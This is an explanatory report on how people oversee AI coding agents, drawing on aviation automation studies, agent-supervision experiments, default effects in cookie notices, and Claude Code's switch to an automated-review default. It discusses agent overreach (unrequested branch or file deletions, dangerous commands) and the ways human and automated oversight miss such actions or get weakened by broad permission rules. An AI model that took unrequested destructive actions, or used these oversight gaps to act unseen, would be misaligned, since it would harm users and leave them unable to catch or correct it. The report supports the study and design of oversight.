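Pilots in a simulator often consented without noticing a problem. Someone who watches and steps in must also notice the problem early enough to stop it. Researchers don't yet seem to have tested both approaches on the same harmful agent actions, so any comparison has to combine quite different studies.

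### Pilots who agreed without noticing

An airliner follows a route and altitudes stored in its flight management computer. When air traffic control sends new instructions over a data link, the cockpit system can load them into the computer automatically. If the pilot has to accept them before they take effect, this step is much like an agent's approval prompt.

In a 1998 survey by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, pilots generally preferred to approve the automation's actions beforehand rather than let it act first. This preference was weaker under time pressure, when their workload was high, or when little was at stake.

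In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) then tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have caught. Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure, which was also one of the conditions in which pilots were most willing to give up consent.

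An earlier paper on the work, Olson and Sarter's *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is reasonable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't expect. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

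*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) explains why pilots miss changes they didn't ask the automation to make, which are very close to overreach by an agent. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend not to scan all their instruments and instead check the indications that would confirm what they expect. For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete the stored altitude limits, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, the limits still apply. A pilot who checks only the runway will find it correct and won't notice that the limits are gone. A programmer who checks only for the change they requested could approve a branch deletion in the same way.

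Too much trust in the machine can't be the whole explanation. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation each made pilots worse at detecting conflicts.

Approving an action without checking it properly can also make it harder to step in later. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, automatic loading of instructions left pilots less aware of the aircraft's current state and less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they reacted late or tried to diagnose an autopilot fault that didn't exist.

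All the pilots in the 2001 experiment were working by consent, so it doesn't show that they would have done better by watching. Conflicts were also far more frequent than on an ordinary flight. That probably made the pilots do better than they normally would, because people find frequent targets more easily than rare ones.

### Too early or too late

Management by exception began as advice for human managers. In 1911, the engineer Frederick Taylor recommended that a manager read only condensed reports in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces the idea from Taylor to automation, where a computer takes the assistant's place.

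They reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that helps classify agents. At level 5, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, as an agent does in manual mode. At level 6, the supervisor has a limited time to veto the action before the machine carries it out. At level 7, the machine acts and then informs the supervisor. An agent running without prompts is closer to level 7 than to level 6, because it doesn't normally pause before each command so the user can object. Pressing the interrupt key can prevent the next action, but usually not the one already on the screen.

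Dekker and Woods studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only when necessary. Working controllers, pilots and dispatchers learned the proposed rules and then dealt with simulated incidents. For controllers, stepping in early was attractive, but it added to their workload and was hard to justify because it sacrificed the extra capacity the system was meant to provide. If they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be deteriorating. A computer that flags exceptions doesn't solve this problem, because it typically raises the alarm too early or too late.

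One reason is that not every anomaly requires intervention. Dekker and Woods use the word "exception" only for a judgement that whoever is in charge isn't handling the anomaly well. A coding agent that breaks a test will often repair it two steps later, and an agent that deletes a folder may be about to recreate it. If users interrupt at every anomaly, they prevent the agent from recovering, but if they wait, it may do more damage. Supervisors of automated steel plants had a similar problem in the 1970s. They didn't know how their actions would interact with the automatic corrections, so they often let faults grow.

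The air traffic study is better evidence that this dilemma exists than of how often it causes harm. It examined how people reasoned about a system nobody had built, and it didn't compare watching with approving.

Another aviation case shows how long people can take to notice an error. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered only "R". The computer matched this to a radio beacon near Bogotá and turned the aircraft almost completely around. According to Olson, the crew took nearly a minute to realise this, and the aircraft hit a mountain. They missed the error when entering the instruction and did not catch it in time while watching the result.

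Even conspicuous signals are easy to miss. Airliners show the autopilot's current mode on the main display, with a green box around it when it changes. Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots failed to detect 30–40% of these changes, according to AeroSafety World (2008). Most of the changes were presumably harmless, so the figure isn't a rate of missed faults. But it suggests that displaying what a machine is doing isn't enough to make people notice it.

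### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it against other evidence, mainly weakens step-by-step approval. Complacency, a related problem in which people check an automated system too rarely, mainly weakens watching and stepping in.

In 1999, the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended an action that reliable instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professionals make similar errors. Olson describes a study in which pilots often accepted risky routes from a planning aid that didn't account for where a storm was heading.

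In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible to complacency, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. They found that it appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Agent users are especially exposed because many use an agent so that they can do something else.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance while it worked but made people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions, as agents routinely do. However, Jamieson and Skraaning found no such trade-off in 2020 when they tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Trained people doing their own jobs may cope better than students in a laboratory.

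### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. It covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still started in manual mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions.

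New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. It says effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving everything.

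The figures do show a change of style. They are much weaker evidence of better supervision.

Some of the increase in interruptions is to be expected, because users who have turned off the prompts must interrupt to stop an action, while users in manual mode can refuse it. But this probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Suppose that experience changed only how often people chose automatic approval, and that both kinds of session had the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and only 1% in manual sessions. A gap that large is possible but unlikely, which suggests that experienced users also interrupt more within the same kind of session.

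Experienced users may be doing harder work, however. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on complex tasks, and longer turns give them more chances to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as beginners' turns, their interruption rate of 9% per turn would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than the beginners' 5%.

The heaviest users are also unusual. Anthropic compared accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least five a day. People who liked working this way may have been more likely to stay, in which case individual users changed less than the averages suggest.

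The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

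Most of these common reasons are ordinary steering, which can make the work better without making it safer. None of them is stopping a dangerous action, though some cases of overreach may fall under "corrections" or "doing too much", and the list leaves out about a third of interruptions.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff also show why the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight. Between August and December 2025, employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic considers this good news, and it probably is. But more interruptions may also be a good sign among customers, so neither count measures whether people are catching the problems they should.

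The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Like a high approval rate, that figure means little unless we know which turns contained a fault.

### Are people watching at all?

Management by exception relies on someone paying attention while the machine works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and when they looked at a log, they mostly skimmed it.

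Instead, they limited the agent beforehand, agreed a plan with it, or reviewed the result afterwards. Many gave the agent small tasks, which it finished so quickly that there was little point in watching. This fits Anthropic's finding that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. But by January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a log for that long.

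Some developers also found that stepping in didn't work well. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. That makes interrupting early more work and gives users another reason to wait.

Reviewing finished work can catch a bug in code that nobody has used yet, but it comes too late to prevent actions that can't be undone. With 17 interviews, mostly at one company, the study can't show how common these habits are, but it casts doubt on the idea that users who turn off prompts are generally watching the agent instead.

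### Faults that people don't notice

Even people who look carefully miss a lot. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

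Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. So people who have missed something usually don't know it, and asking whether they are sure helps little.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made at least one check beyond the required one, but often chose the wrong check. In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

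Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agent tools made no detectable difference. This weakens the case that Anthropic's experienced users supervise better because they have used agents more, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

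Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues consider it only suggestive. If the effect is real, it weakens the case for watching, because people using an agent that is nearly always right will keep becoming less alert.

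Longer review wasn't enough in a Microsoft study either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees to judge whether a web-browsing agent's answers were right. Each person used both the existing log of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes for each.

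Accuracy was 73% with the old display and 77% with the new one. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from participants no longer rejecting correct answers. The new display helped them find errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. Participants who were fooled often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and someone watching the process live would have the same problem.

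An earlier part of the same research came closer to live supervision. Twelve employees ran three tasks at once, one of which was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of the six users noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

These studies measured wrong code and wrong answers, not harmful actions. A destructive command may be easier to recognise than a subtle error in a billing function. But the participants had several minutes to examine finished work, which someone watching a running agent doesn't have.

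### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

One experiment asked people to watch an agent act and stop it if necessary. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a ticked box that agrees to data sharing or a false claim that registration is required. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a browser, on the other eight by watching recordings of it. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

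The text of the study reports that people avoided more of the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. The detailed results show an improvement in ten tasks, no difference in four and a decline in two. More importantly, the comparison is with people working alone, so some of the improvement may be the agent's doing. Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs in a test without a supervisor. At the other five, it had stopped to ask the user. Averaging the results separately for the two groups of tasks gives a clearer picture:

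| Average share of people who avoided the manipulation | Working alone | Supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks in which Operator avoided it unaided | 90% | 98% |
| 5 tasks in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Supervision therefore looked nearly perfect on tasks where the agent hardly needed it. When the outcome depended on the person, people still fell for the manipulation almost half the time, though less often than when they worked alone. A pause from the agent, or seeing someone else perform the task, may have helped. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual results are very uncertain.

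Participants mostly accepted what Operator did until something surprised them. They often then stopped the task before it was finished, for instance because the agent hadn't scrolled through the terms and conditions. This sometimes protected them from a trick they hadn't recognised. When nothing surprised them, several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. Participants reported noticing slightly fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent was doing something, which left them less attention for the website.

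The recordings made supervision simpler than in real use, since participants couldn't take over the browser. Knowing that they were expected to watch probably made them more attentive than ordinary users, while protecting a fictional person's data probably made them less attentive.

### When watching could catch more

A person who watches has to notice a harmful action and then stop it in time, so the chance of success is the product of those two probabilities. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. A watcher who noticed 39% of harmful actions, the rate at which programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed hidden defects, would match the testers by acting in time on just over a third of the actions they noticed. But someone who approves each action and refuses 60% of overreach, as participants in Yan's study did, would do better than this watcher even if the watcher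 always acted in time. The studies involve very different faults, so these figures only illustrate what the answer depends on.

Users who watch an agent can realistically step in on time when harm builds up slowly. Someone who glances at the screen every few minutes can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program, and can usually restore the old version. But they will almost never be in time to stop a single command that deletes the only copy of a file or publishes a password. Only a check before the command runs, by a person or by automated review, can help in those cases.

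Irreversible actions may be rare enough to ask about individually. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Asking only about those would produce one prompt every 125 actions, while OpenAI's figures suggest that a Codex user in manual mode gets about one every 14. However, Claude had limited information and couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. A program that decides when to ask would have the same uncertainty, and any irreversible action it misclassified would run without a prompt.

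The two approaches also differ when nobody is watching, because an unanswered prompt at least stops the agent, whereas an agent that relies on someone to interrupt it keeps going. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed someone who scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

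## How much do defaults change what people choose?

A person who isn't watching an agent work relies on the permission mode the session started in. That mode is often the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. People tend to end up with the default even when changing it is easy. Researchers have found this default effect in many kinds of decisions, although they disagree about its typical size.

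The closest experimental evidence for agent tools comes from cookie notices, the pop-ups in which websites ask permission to track visitors. People answering a cookie notice, like people choosing a permission mode, decide quickly what software may do while they are trying to do something else.

### Why people stay with the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people tend to keep defaults. Changing a default takes effort, since a person has to find the setting, understand the alternatives and pick one. People may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever set it knows what suits most users. Finally, they may treat the default as something they already have, so changing it means giving something up, and losses generally weigh more than gains of the same size.

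When people weigh losses from the default more heavily than gains, the same person can end up keeping whichever setting she starts with. Suppose a programmer values the control of manual mode at 6 units and the time saved by automated review at 10, and that losses count double. If she starts in manual mode, switching brings a gain of 10 and a loss that feels like 12, so she stays. If she starts in automated review, switching brings a gain of 6 and a loss that feels like 20, so she stays again. The default stops mattering only if she values one benefit more than twice as much as the other.

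The remedy depends on why users keep the default. Putting the switch on the main screen would weaken the default's effect if they keep it because changing it takes effort, but would do little if they keep it because they think the maker recommends it.

In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new US state and to decide whether to be organ donors. 42% chose to be donors when the state's default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. Among people who had to choose without a default, 79% agreed to donate. Changing the default took one click, so effort can't explain much of the 40-point gap. The donor default produced almost the same result as no default, which suggests that the effect came mostly from the non-donor default reducing the number of people who chose to donate.

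The choice was hypothetical, which probably made people easier to sway. Comparisons between countries show even larger gaps, but these need more careful interpretation because in a country that presumes consent, everyone who does nothing counts as having agreed, including people who have never thought about it.

### How much of the effect survives correction?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-in and opt-out defaults, covering 73,675 people. When people had to opt out of an option rather than opt in, its uptake was higher by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, the difference was about 27 percentage points. Because they excluded comparisons with people who had no default, these figures measure the difference between two opposite defaults and can't show how far either one moved people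 from what they would have chosen without a default.

Results varied widely. In 46 of the 58 comparisons, the default had a clear effect in the expected direction. In 10 it had no clear effect, and in 2 it made people less likely to choose the default option. Defaults worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones, and better when the design made the default look like advice or the status quo. How easy it was to switch away from the default did not explain the differences, perhaps because switching was easy in many of the experiments. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), however, sorted a wider range of interventions into six types and found that those that changed how much effort a choice took had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations.

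All these averages may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't. The main dispute over this concerns nudges, which are changes in how choices are presented, including defaults. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data with models that allow for missing results, and the average fell to 0.04 (*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, 2022). Szaszi, Higney and colleagues also found a corrected average of about zero (*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, 2022).

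Maier and colleagues separately estimated the effect of nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults and changes in effort or in the range of options. This group did better than nudges in general. Correcting for publication bias cut its average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. If half of people would otherwise pick an option, effects of that size would raise the share to about 56% or 61%. The estimates are very uncertain, and the data are compatible both with no average effect and with a rise to more than 70%.

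Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check for missing studies of defaults, however, suggested that studies with larger effects were missing, and that including them would raise the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advise caution, because such checks can mislead when results differ this much between studies.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero averages in both reanalyses depend on assuming that the true effects of nudges are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the reported effects are positive, a symmetric spread around zero implies that many negative results were never reported. If most nudges instead have small effects and a few have large ones, few negative results would have to be missing, and the data can't show which explanation is right. The article's corrected average, using only the positive effects, is 0.37.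 This is a fair objection to the claim that nudges don't work, but it is less useful for predicting what an untested nudge will do, because an average that leaves out the failures is bound to be positive.

The average effect of nudges was 1.4 percentage points in trials run by two government nudge units, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) attributes about 70% of the difference to selective publication. However, its main analysis excluded defaults because only one trial had changed a default.

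Defaults do change what people choose, but the effect has no dependable typical size. The 27-point average is probably too high, and the corrected estimates for the wider group of structural nudges are roughly 6 to 11 points. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that both the raw and the corrected averages mean little because they pool such different studies. A large experiment on a similar choice is a better guide to what a particular default will do than these averages.

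### Boxes ticked in advance

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. In one of its three experiments, with about 36,500 visitors, some notices had a tick box for each purpose, such as analytics or marketing, or for each company that would receive data. The boxes started either ticked or empty, and visitors could change them before submitting.

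Around 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the notice's boxes were pre-ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the boxes started out empty. These shares include the many visitors who never touched the notice. Among visitors who either accepted or refused every purpose, 83.55% accepted with pre-ticked boxes and 0.16% (2 of 1,239) with empty ones. Records from about 2,000 other websites show the same pattern, with acceptance at 98.84% for pre-ticked boxes and 5.59% for empty ones.

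Neither starting point shows what visitors really wanted. When visitors had two plain buttons, "Accept" and "Decline", more accepted than declined. Many people who would press one button to accept evidently won't tick four boxes to get the same result. The effect of ticked boxes therefore combines the default with the effort of changing it. This effect is far larger than the roughly five points that Böhme and Köpsell found for a default button in a simple consent dialog in their 2010 experiment.

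When the boxes were already ticked, visitors still declined about as often as they did with a "Decline" button, although it took them five or six more clicks.

### Highlighted buttons and hidden alternatives

Designers can also steer people without selecting anything for them, by highlighting the option they want people to choose or moving the alternative to another page. These techniques differ from a default because a person who does nothing hasn't agreed to anything, but notices often combine them with defaults.

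Utz and colleagues tested highlighting on a notice whose only choice was "Accept". Turning a plain text link into a coloured button raised acceptance from 39.2% to 50.8% on mobile devices and from 21.1% to 26.9% on desktops. Some of the increase may have come from visitors who just wanted to dismiss the notice and could now see how.

Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, looked at whether people knew what they had agreed to. They asked 150 university students to search for a flight on a mock website, without telling them the study was about cookies. All the boxes in the cookie dialog started unticked. One group also saw a bright yellow "Select all and confirm" button next to a grey one that confirmed only the boxes they had ticked.

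| | With the yellow button | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted all three purposes | 54% | 23% |
| Accepted none | 32% | 50% |
| Correctly recalled their choice | 73.5% | 90% |

Average regret in the group with the yellow button rose from 2.30 to 2.69 on a five-point scale once students learned what they had accepted. The small rise in the group without the button could be due to chance. Only 56% of those who pressed the yellow button correctly remembered what they had agreed to. Across this group and another that saw a similar button with a single purpose, 19 of the 55 people who pressed either button had also ticked at least one box themselves, which suggests that some expected the button to confirm their own selection.

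Besides standing out by its colour, the yellow button let people accept everything in one click, while students without it had to tick three boxes. The experiment therefore tested the colour and the shortcut together, and the shortcut may have mattered more.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, did separate the two. They recruited 563 people in the US who installed a browser extension, visited 20 assigned websites, and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension picked one of six designs at random for each new website where it showed a cookie notice. It passed the person's answer on to the website where it could, so the choices had real consequences.

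With a neutral design that showed every option, people accepted all cookies on 65% of the assigned websites and 61% of those they visited on their own. Putting "accept" first raised acceptance by less than four percentage points, even when the other buttons were also greyed out. Hiding an option behind a settings button had a much larger effect: hiding "reject" reduced rejections by 17.8 points on the assigned websites and 9.4 points during ordinary browsing, while hiding "accept" reduced acceptance by 46 and 43 points, respectively.

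*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and much smaller field experiment, also found a large effect. The researchers inserted consent notices into the everyday browsing of 40 people. Removing "reject all" from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The option was still available further in, but 93% of interactions never went beyond the first page. Afterwards, 11 participants said their answers didn't match the settings they wanted. The participants were mostly students, recruited through a mailing list and one researcher's own contacts, so the size of the effect may differ for other people.

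| Change to the notice | Experiment | Effect on accepting all cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | Utz and colleagues | From under 0.1% to about 30% (mobile) or 10% (desktop) |
| Only button highlighted | Utz and colleagues | Up 12 points (mobile) or 6 (desktop) |
| "Accept" put first and others greyed out | Farronato and colleagues | Up 3 to 4 points |
| "Reject" moved off the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | Up 22 to 23 points |
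| "Reject" moved off the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Up 5 to 8 points |
| "Accept" moved off the first page | Farronato and colleagues | Down 43 to 46 points |

Hiding "reject" had a smaller effect on acceptance in Farronato and colleagues' experiment partly because people could also close the notice or accept only some kinds of cookie. Only about half of the drop in rejections turned into full acceptance, and those two choices accounted for most of the rest.

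When people close the notice without choosing, the website applies its own default. With the neutral design, people closed 22% of the notices they saw during ordinary browsing, more than they rejected. Most US websites treat closing the notice as acceptance, but 52% of participants believed it meant rejection, so some people who thought they had refused tracking had allowed it. An agent's permission mode could mislead users in the same way if they assumed that an untouched setting was the cautious one.

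### One setting or many questions

Farronato and colleagues also estimated each design's value to users, counting the time they spent and how well the outcome matched what they wanted. Each neutral notice took about 7 seconds, which would add up to about $4 of a person's time per week if every website showed one. If websites had to keep showing notices, the best policy was to display all the options clearly and treat closing the notice as acceptance, because most participants were willing to accept.

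Choosing once for the whole browser was worth $3.70 more per person per week than the best notice, even when users understood the default. People whose choices varied between websites also gained, because the time they saved was worth more than the chance to decide separately for each site.

This supports using a single setting in place of repeated questions, but whether that is better depends on the stakes. A wrong answer to a cookie notice usually does very little harm, and the harm is about the same on most websites. A permission mode covers actions that range from running a test to deleting a shared branch, so one setting for all of them could do far more harm. The people in the experiment were also paid volunteers from one country, although a later version of *Designing Consent* (Lin, 2026) reports that a follow-up survey found similar privacy attitudes in Europe.

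### A default that stopped an attack

Security defaults are harder to evaluate because success means an attack didn't happen. Microsoft's decision to block macros by default in Office files from the internet is a useful case because attackers visibly changed their behaviour.

A macro is a small program inside a document. For years, attackers emailed documents with malicious macros and persuaded people to run them. Office disabled these macros by default, but it showed a yellow bar with an "Enable Content" button, so people could run them with one click. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and replace the yellow bar with a red one that has only a link to more information. To run the macro anyway, a user typically has to save the file, open its properties and tick a box to unblock it.

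The security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, their use of other file types, such as disk images, compressed archives and Windows shortcuts, rose by nearly 175%.

Attackers seem to have been responding partly to Microsoft's announcements, since the block hadn't reached most users by June. Microsoft had also announced in October 2021 that it would disable an older type of Excel macro, so the fall can't be credited to one change. The figures are good evidence that attackers expected the new default to work. They are much weaker evidence that users became safer overall, because Proofpoint counted attempted attacks, not infected computers.

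Macros were off by default both before and after the change, but afterward users could no longer turn them on with one click. This makes it a case of a hidden alternative as much as a default. An agent that stops before each command but offers a prominent "yes" is more like the old yellow bar, where one click was enough.

### When people override the default

Defaults lose much of their power when people know what they want. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that how strongly a nudge affects people depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, but not on whether they are told about the nudge. The people who cleared every ticked box in Utz and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, as does a participant in Nouwens and colleagues' study who rejected every notice however many clicks it took.

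The effect of a default may also depend on how long people have to decide. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, found that a default's advantage became trivial or disappeared when people had more time. That would help explain why defaults are so effective in cookie notices, which people typically answer within seconds.

People also override defaults that keep bothering them. In a 2013 study, Zachary Brown and colleagues changed the default settings of office thermostats at the OECD, an international organisation, for six weeks in winter. Lowering the default by 1°C led employees to choose cooler settings, but lowering it by 2°C had less effect, probably because more of them felt cold and turned the heating up. The default also had less effect on employees who had often adjusted their thermostats before the study.

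Like the colder thermostat setting, a default that requires frequent approvals keeps bothering people, which gives them a reason to change it. Suppose that changing an agent's mode takes two minutes and answering a prompt takes 10 seconds. A user would recover those two minutes after avoiding 12 prompts. At the rate OpenAI reports, a Codex user in manual mode would see that many in about 170 actions. People can leave a default pension contribution alone for years because it never interrupts them.

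A stricter default can protect people less if it annoys them into choosing a much looser setting than they would have accepted at the start. This may have happened with the Vista users who turned off User Account Control. By contrast, someone whose agent never asks for approval by default has no daily reason to look for a stricter mode, and may not think about the setting until something goes wrong.

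## What happens when an agent tool starts in automatic instead of manual mode?

Anthropic has used both starting modes in Claude Code on a large scale. Until August 2026, sessions started in manual mode unless the user chose otherwise, and many users had weakened that mode so much that most of the actions an agent could take no longer needed their approval. Most interactive sessions now start in automated review. In the available tests, automated review catches far more of the clearly dangerous commands than people do, but it does badly when the user's instructions are ambiguous.

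### How the manual default wore away

Anthropic introduced automated review as an option in March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called the existing manual default "purposefully conservative" because the agent had to ask before every file change and shell command.

By June, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

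Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as permissive. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they cover all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits nearly anything. If they cover only the rule writers, about a quarter of all users wrote such a rule.

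Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI. One settings file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with approvals turned off.

Not all of this is carelessness, since the 62% figure combines people who turned off every check with people who once told the agent to stop asking about a routine test command. Anthropic recommends bypass mode for isolated environments, and some of the sessions that started in that mode may have been running in one. Heavy users also start more sessions, so 25% of sessions could come from a much smaller share of users. The other 38% of users kept the default and had never used bypass mode or "don't ask again", though some of them may have been new.

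The lack of a middle option may also have contributed to the erosion. Anthropic brought automated review to its Pro plan only in late May, according to its *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). Before that, Pro subscribers tired of prompts had to write rules, set up a sandbox or turn the checks off.

### Who got the new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review the default for people on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It left out Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through its API or a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, to give their administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, automated review is now the default in interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Soldani (2026) reports the same in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, after checking the documentation on 12 November.

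Claude Code still starts in manual mode only for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA (the US health privacy law) and for scripts that run it with nobody present. A script can't answer a prompt, so in these runs Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged approval in advance.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again starting with Pro, Max and Team. Many people who use those apps aren't programmers. Anthropic says the safety data it published in August are specifically for Claude Code, so they support this second change less strongly.

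After the change, users who had never set a default mode saw a notice, and their new sessions started in automated review. Those who had chosen another mode in their settings kept it, although Claude Code could ask them once whether to switch. The change therefore moved users who had stayed in manual mode through inertia, but let those who had deliberately chosen bypass mode stay in it.

The new default was stricter than the old one for people who had written broad rules in manual mode. Automated review suspends rules that allow nearly any command, such as one covering everything that starts with `python`, until the user changes mode. It therefore checks many commands that used to run without review.

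### Where other agent tools start

OpenAI has kept the user in charge of approvals by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with network access off and works in a sandbox that usually covers only the current project. It asks the user about actions outside the sandbox unless they have turned on its automated reviewer. OpenAI configures Codex to use the reviewer for its own staff, and by April, most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside the company came from sessions with the reviewer on.

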